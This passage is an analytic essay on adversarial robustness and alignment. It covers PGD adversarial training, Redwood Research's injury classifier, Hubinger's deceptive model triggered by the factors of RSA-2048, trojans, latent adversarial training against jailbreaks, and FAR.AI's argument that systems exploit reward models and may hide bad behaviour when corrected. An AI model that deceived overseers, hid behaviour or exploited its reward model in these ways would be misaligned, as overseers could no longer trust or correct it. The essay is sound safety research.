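A stronger attack removed most of the robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained networks with the released code. Under AutoAttack, the networks' robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, but the randomness and the combining rule were hiding the information that such attacks need. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a simple average and averaged over the randomness to find perturbations, then tested these on the unmodified networks. Robust accuracy fell to 11% and 14%, respectively.

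These figures are corrected, because Fort found a bug in the first version of the attack that made the perturbations up to ten times too large. They come from 100 test images per dataset and from networks without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported 78% and 51% for versions with some adversarial training, but Zhang and colleagues did not attack those models, which were not public.

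The attacks on these networks still often looked meaningful to people, so the hypothesis can't be used to test for robustness. Robust networks tend to have interpretable gradients, but so can networks that aren't robust. Someone who trusted this model under attack because its features looked human would have been wrong. Fort's analogy doesn't depend on the defence working, and the defence's failure arguably shows how hard the problem is.

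Fort also believes that no small change to a picture of a cat could make a person see a rocket, for example. The wormhole study comes closest to a counterexample, though only if a budget of 30 counts as small.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some alignment researchers hope that capable models will learn human concepts without special training. The researcher John Wentworth made this hope more precise with his natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that keeps what matters about a thing from far away and drops the rest. For example, an astronomer can treat a star as a single point when calculating a planet's orbit. Wentworth proposed that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on approximately the same ones. If he is right, an AI system would probably have something close to our concept of a tree,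 and perhaps of more important things, and people could use those concepts to specify what they want.

Non-robust features look like a counterexample, and an awkward one, because different network designs did converge on them even though they aren't human concepts.

*The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers a defence. It draws on the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's picture of how models change as they become stronger. Very simple models are easy to understand, stronger ones fall into a "valley of confused abstractions" because they can't yet express the concepts they need, and models closer to human level become understandable again. The post places adversarial examples in this valley but attributes them more to the data than to the model's size, because a still photograph with one label leaves out the movement,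 depth and context from which people learn what things are.

This is plausible, but the author agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that robust and interpretable models will need people to build human priors into training, and that more data of the same kind won't be enough. This is a large concession, because if people have to supply those priors, the structure of the world explains less of why models learn human-like concepts than the hypothesis suggests. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, in which learners converge only when their data and background knowledge are similar enough, but it gives less reason to expect human-like concepts.

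Other results give partial support to each side. Five of the ten ordinary networks in the metamer study had trained on larger datasets, but people recognised their late-stage metamers no more often than chance. So the extra data had not brought them out of the valley, though all ten networks are small by the standards of 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared models with one another and found that stronger models increasingly agree about which items are close neighbours, while a calibrated measure of overall similarity shows no systematic trend with scale. For example, two models could both place wolves next to dogs but arrange other animals differently.

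The philosopher Cameron Buckner has asked whether these inscrutable features are real properties of objects that people miss, or artefacts of the way networks process images. An artefact can still carry information, as lens flare does about the sun's position even though it comes from the camera. The relabelling experiment can't settle the question, because an artefact can also predict the right label. Li and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer poorly between training methods suggests that at least some of these features are artefacts. That would be less of a problem for Wentworth's hypothesis, which is about summaries of the world, but it wouldn't help anyone trying to interpret a network's concepts.

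*Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes a more modest alternative based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move efficiently through water, but also because both have a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water and look nothing like them. Similarly, learners may converge on a concept when they share data, pressures and the right design, then diverge when one of these changes.

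The post's main example from vision is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network. An attack on the network that turns a cloud into a mountain adds a dark outline and reuses the white of the cloud as snow. The post's author concludes that learners trained on internet images converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if their design handles several scales at once.

The author doesn't mention the later attack, which undermines part of the example. The post treats agreement as superficial if it breaks under a small amount of optimisation. By that standard the multi-resolution network's agreement with people was superficial too, since changes of at most 8/255 per pixel cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89% to 11%, and some of those changes had no visible meaning. This result is fairly consistent with the post's general thesis, which allows for agreement that looks solid but isn't.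 Adversarially trained networks would have been a better example, because their robustness has held up much better under attack and the tests on people show real but partial convergence.

### Having a concept and acting on it

The 2026 post takes up this question because of moral concepts. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, learned a general concept of good. If that concept matches the human one only in ordinary cases, relying on it for important decisions would be dangerous. Even a perfect match would not determine how the model uses the concept. As one commenter on the post pointed out, people have the concepts of egoism and altruism without being completely egoistic or altruistic.

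A version of this gap appears even in image classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network call a dog a car, the features in its intermediate layers are still mostly dog-like, so the network has relevant information that its final answer doesn't reflect. The intermediate layers can be attacked too, since Zhang and colleagues beat a network that combines the layers' predictions by attacking those predictions together.

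For an AI system with goals, the gap could be much harder to close. One proposal, "alignment by default", is to let a model learn a concept of human values from data and then train a second system to use that concept as its goal. According to *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*, Wentworth gave this only a 10–20% chance of working, even if the model contains a simple representation of human values. The post gives a related reason for scepticism. A system that can represent human values can probably also represent what people say about their values, and the second concept will predict human feedback better, so training on feedback would favour the wrong one. Robust training in the lab's sense wouldn't help to choose between them, because both are concepts that people have and neither depends on tiny changes to the input.

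## Projected gradient descent as a model for adversarial training in alignment

Alignment researchers have also borrowed adversarial training, which trains a model on its worst cases. The method appeals to people who worry that an AI system could behave well almost all the time but fail disastrously once. With images, though, it relies on a strict limit on what the attacker may change, and there is no obvious equivalent for an AI system acting in the world.

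### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of robust training into one formula.

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the perturbation set. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker searches for the most damaging change δ, and in the outer minimization, the trainer searches for weights that withstand it.

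If the loss is low for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the group approximated it with PGD:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the image.
2. Work out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and move it by a fixed step α in that direction.
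3. Return any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection, Π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then update the network's weights on the resulting image.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.03 and the step is 0.02. If the search starts at the original value and brightening the pixel raises the loss, the first step raises the brightness to 0.52. The second raises it to 0.54, which exceeds the budget, so the projection pulls it back to 0.53.

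PGD could in principle get stuck on a mediocre attack. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they couldn't rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss.

Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training, and also on the size of the network. When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained against a one-step attack resisted that attack but had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class, while larger ones learned the task.

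On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the group's network was 98.8% accurate on unmodified images and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The group called the second result "far from satisfactory" but thought robust networks might be within reach. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until 2020 and then barely moved for four years, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

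### Whether training can remove the "squiggles"

Zack M. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, explains why this matters for alignment. If an AI system uses a learned function to judge whether an action is good, the function might be right about almost all ordinary actions and still be unsafe, because a system that searches hard for highly rated actions will tend to find the ones the function wrongly rates as good.

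Davis illustrates the gap with an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so a deliberate search could still find errors.

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that gradient descent would keep leaving "weird squiggles" of this kind in what networks learn. He expected that when people were trying to build human-level AI, a powerful intelligence could still find these squiggles, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that classifying every perturbed image correctly probably just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. He thought adversarial training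 would probably work with enough of both.

Davis, who disclaims expertise, leans tentatively towards Christiano, mainly because of the wormhole study, in which attacks on robust networks also changed what people saw. The study is reasonable evidence for that view, but it can't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about flaws that a powerful intelligence could find, and PGD is a much weaker search method. Christiano's prediction is also hard to refute, since he didn't say how much capacity and data would be enough. The 2017 results on network size support his view that more capacity helps, but the plateau after 2020 suggests that the amount needed may be very large.

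A commenter on Davis's post objected that adversarial training needs a defined set of attacks and a trusted label for each attacked input. For images, the perturbation set provides both, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a change too small to notice. A search over real-world actions has no such boundary, and an action close to a good one may be terrible. People could label the unfamiliar cases themselves, but this would be slow and expensive, and human judgement may also have adversarial examples. This objection seems more serious to me than the dispute over capacity, because extra capacity would not solve the problem even if Christiano were right about images.

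Davis returned to the subject in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026), a critique of the document Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models. Davis accepts that language models have a nuanced understanding of human values, but doubts that their concepts match human ones precisely enough to be "robust to optimization". Claude and people might agree about what is good in today's world, but disagree about whatever a future Claude finds by searching hard for improvements. Davis therefore wants the document to emphasize corrigibility more strongly, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

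The two posts are compatible, since squiggles that training could remove may still exist. But the 2026 argument rests on the general behaviour of high-dimensional spaces, and Davis doesn't measure how robust a language model's moral concepts are to search. Davis also concedes that human preferences may not be robust either. If so, the problem may be the powerful search itself rather than who judges its results, and the case for corrigibility depends more on another of Davis's points, that people can't take back control once they have given it away.

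### Attacks without a size limit

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce during training. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has factored. No attacker can construct that input today, but someone may publish the factors after the model's release.

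Hubinger builds on Christiano's proposal to let the attacker describe a bad input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing it. Hubinger then multiplies the probability that a matching input will turn up after release by the probability that the model will misbehave if it does. If the first is 2% and the second is 100%, the risk is 2%, and training penalises the model accordingly.

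The trainer can't run the model on a description, so an overseer has to judge how the model would behave. Hubinger's overseer is a more capable version of the model, with people involved at least at first. To inspect the model's internals, the overseer needs tools that a deceptive model can't fool. The proposal therefore replaces finding the input with understanding the model, which may be no easier.

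*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct approach tried by the research organisation Redwood Research. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier was meant to filter out any continuation that described a character being injured. An attack succeeded if the classifier let such a continuation through. Removing the limit on how much an attacker could change the text meant that people had to provide the labels.

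The team began with 166,210 labelled examples and ran three rounds of attack and retraining:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand.
- A language model paraphrased the contractors' successful attacks, giving 12,514 more.
- Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

Training on all three sets doubled the average time that contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It did not reduce failures on randomly sampled text. Both the first and the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples, though two misses are too few to rule out a real difference. Ordinary performance did not obviously decline, but the filter was strict from the start and rejected about a quarter of harmless text.

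In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it "fell well short" of its goal and that its original announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher had found a continuation in which a character plainly dies violently. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

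Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. The image networks trained against a one-step attack had failed similarly. Mądry and colleagues could fix this with a stronger automatic search, but Redwood had no equivalent for text. Redwood had also asked the contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, which gave them a reason to write borderline cases.

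The project is weak evidence about alignment in either direction, because the classifier was small and the team updated it only once while collecting attacks with the tool. The classifier could also fail because it didn't understand that a sentence implied an injury, which is a lack of ability rather than a bad goal. The team proposed testing catastrophes that only a competent model could cause, such as hacking a data centre, because a model able to do that should also be able to refrain from it.

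### Perturbing activations instead of text

PGD doesn't transfer directly to language models because it relies on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and words are discrete. Latent adversarial training avoids this problem by perturbing the model's internal activations, which are continuous.

One version appears as a point of comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026). Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. For each prompt, the trainer has a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ:

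min_θ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖₂ < 6

The attacker uses 16 steps of PGD to search for a change to the activations that makes the harmless answer unlikely and the harmful one likely. The trainer then adjusts the model to prefer the harmless answer despite that change.

This restores both things that the commenter on Davis's post said were missing, because the attack set is a ball of fixed size and the label stays valid when the prompt hasn't changed. The method also resembles Hubinger's idea, since the trainer doesn't need to know which input would trigger bad behaviour, only to reach an internal state like the one that input would cause. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) therefore tested the method on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and on attacks not used in training, with models of up to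 7 billion parameters.

But the ball is harder to interpret for activations than for images. A small change to a photograph doesn't change what it shows, whereas nobody knows in general what a given distance between activations means. The ball may include perturbations that no prompt could produce and exclude some that real prompts do produce. Robustness within the ball therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to text that people can actually type.

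According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), the method improves robustness but needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness, a loss that resembles the drop in accuracy in image classifiers. The paper reports that training on personality traits instead of harmful requests gives comparable robustness with a thousandth of the data. As *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains, the attacker perturbs the model's activations until it agrees with an undesirable statement about itself, and training teaches it to keep giving the desirable response.

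That result would be encouraging if it holds up, because the training data contain none of the harms that the model later has to resist. Another variant, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), reduces the compute needed for training by computing the attack on a simplified version of the model. The paper tests only language models used as classifiers and leaves open-ended writing for later, although most of the worry about harmful answers concerns open-ended writing.

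### Whether alignment depends on robustness

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI argues that most plans for aligning AI will fail if models remain exploitable. These plans use helper models to train or check the main system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the main system learns to score well with it. Training therefore pushes the main system to find the reward model's mistakes. FAR.AI rates this risk high for learned reward models and lower for tools that only inspect a finished system, which has less chance to learn to fool them.

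FAR.AI's best evidence that ability doesn't bring robustness comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an attacker with less than 14% of the computing power used to train the superhuman Go program KataGo, and the attacker beat KataGo in 97% of their games. FAR.AI also cites the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 as a reason to expect the most capable systems to be especially vulnerable. The theorem can't support this by itself, because it concerns a problem built to have such a trade-off. The Go result is more relevant because KataGo is a real system that already played better than people.

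In early 2023, FAR.AI subjectively guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

Critics reply that poor robustness mostly makes training less sample-efficient, so developers need more human feedback to get the same result. When the main system starts exploiting a flaw in the reward model, people mark down the bad answers, and the reward model improves. The reward model only has to be accurate about what the main system currently does. Larger models have also tended to need less feedback, and some training methods learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

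FAR.AI responds that the amount of extra feedback could be enormous if people have to correct most flaws one by one. It also sees little reason to expect accidental adversarial training to make models robust when deliberate adversarial training hasn't. It adds that a system already rewarded for bad behaviour might respond to correction by hiding that behaviour.

The critics seem right about ordinary training in which people can recognise a bad answer and tolerate a few. Their reply is much weaker when people can't tell that an answer is bad, when AI systems do most of the supervising, or when a single failure would be catastrophic. FAR.AI would rather develop alignment methods that still work when the supervising systems have flaws than rely mainly on making models robust.

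### Knowing whether a defence works

Carlini gives similar advice for a different reason. Researchers wrote about 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress, even though the goal was clear and the attacks were easy to automate. For example, Carlini took a defence from a leading security conference and changed one character in the evaluation code. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 5%, compared with 92% on ordinary images.

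Alignment researchers have a harder target, because nobody can write a formula for "never explains how to build a bomb" as they can for "gives the correct label". Carlini says defending text might be easier because there are fewer possible inputs. But he says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and he doubts anyone can do the same for a language model. He therefore urges alignment researchers to avoid problems that require solving adversarial examples first.

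Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, show that an old check for faulty robustness tests no longer works for language models. An attacker with no limit on changes should always beat an image classifier, because they can swap in a different picture, so if a defence survives, the test must be faulty. With language models, automated attacks often fail even without a limit, while people still find attacks that work. An automated attack may therefore fail because it is weak rather than because the defence is strong.

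Scoring is also unreliable. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some of these judges do only slightly better than guessing. Some benchmarks also count copying protected text as a robustness failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one kind of harm at a time on open models that other researchers can attack, and using shared benchmarks and public leaderboards.

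These problems directly affect latent adversarial training. Researchers can measure how well a model resists perturbations to its activations, but they need text attacks to find out whether this resistance protects the model in use. If those attacks are weak, a model can look robust because nobody has searched well enough for inputs that break it, as many image classifiers once did.
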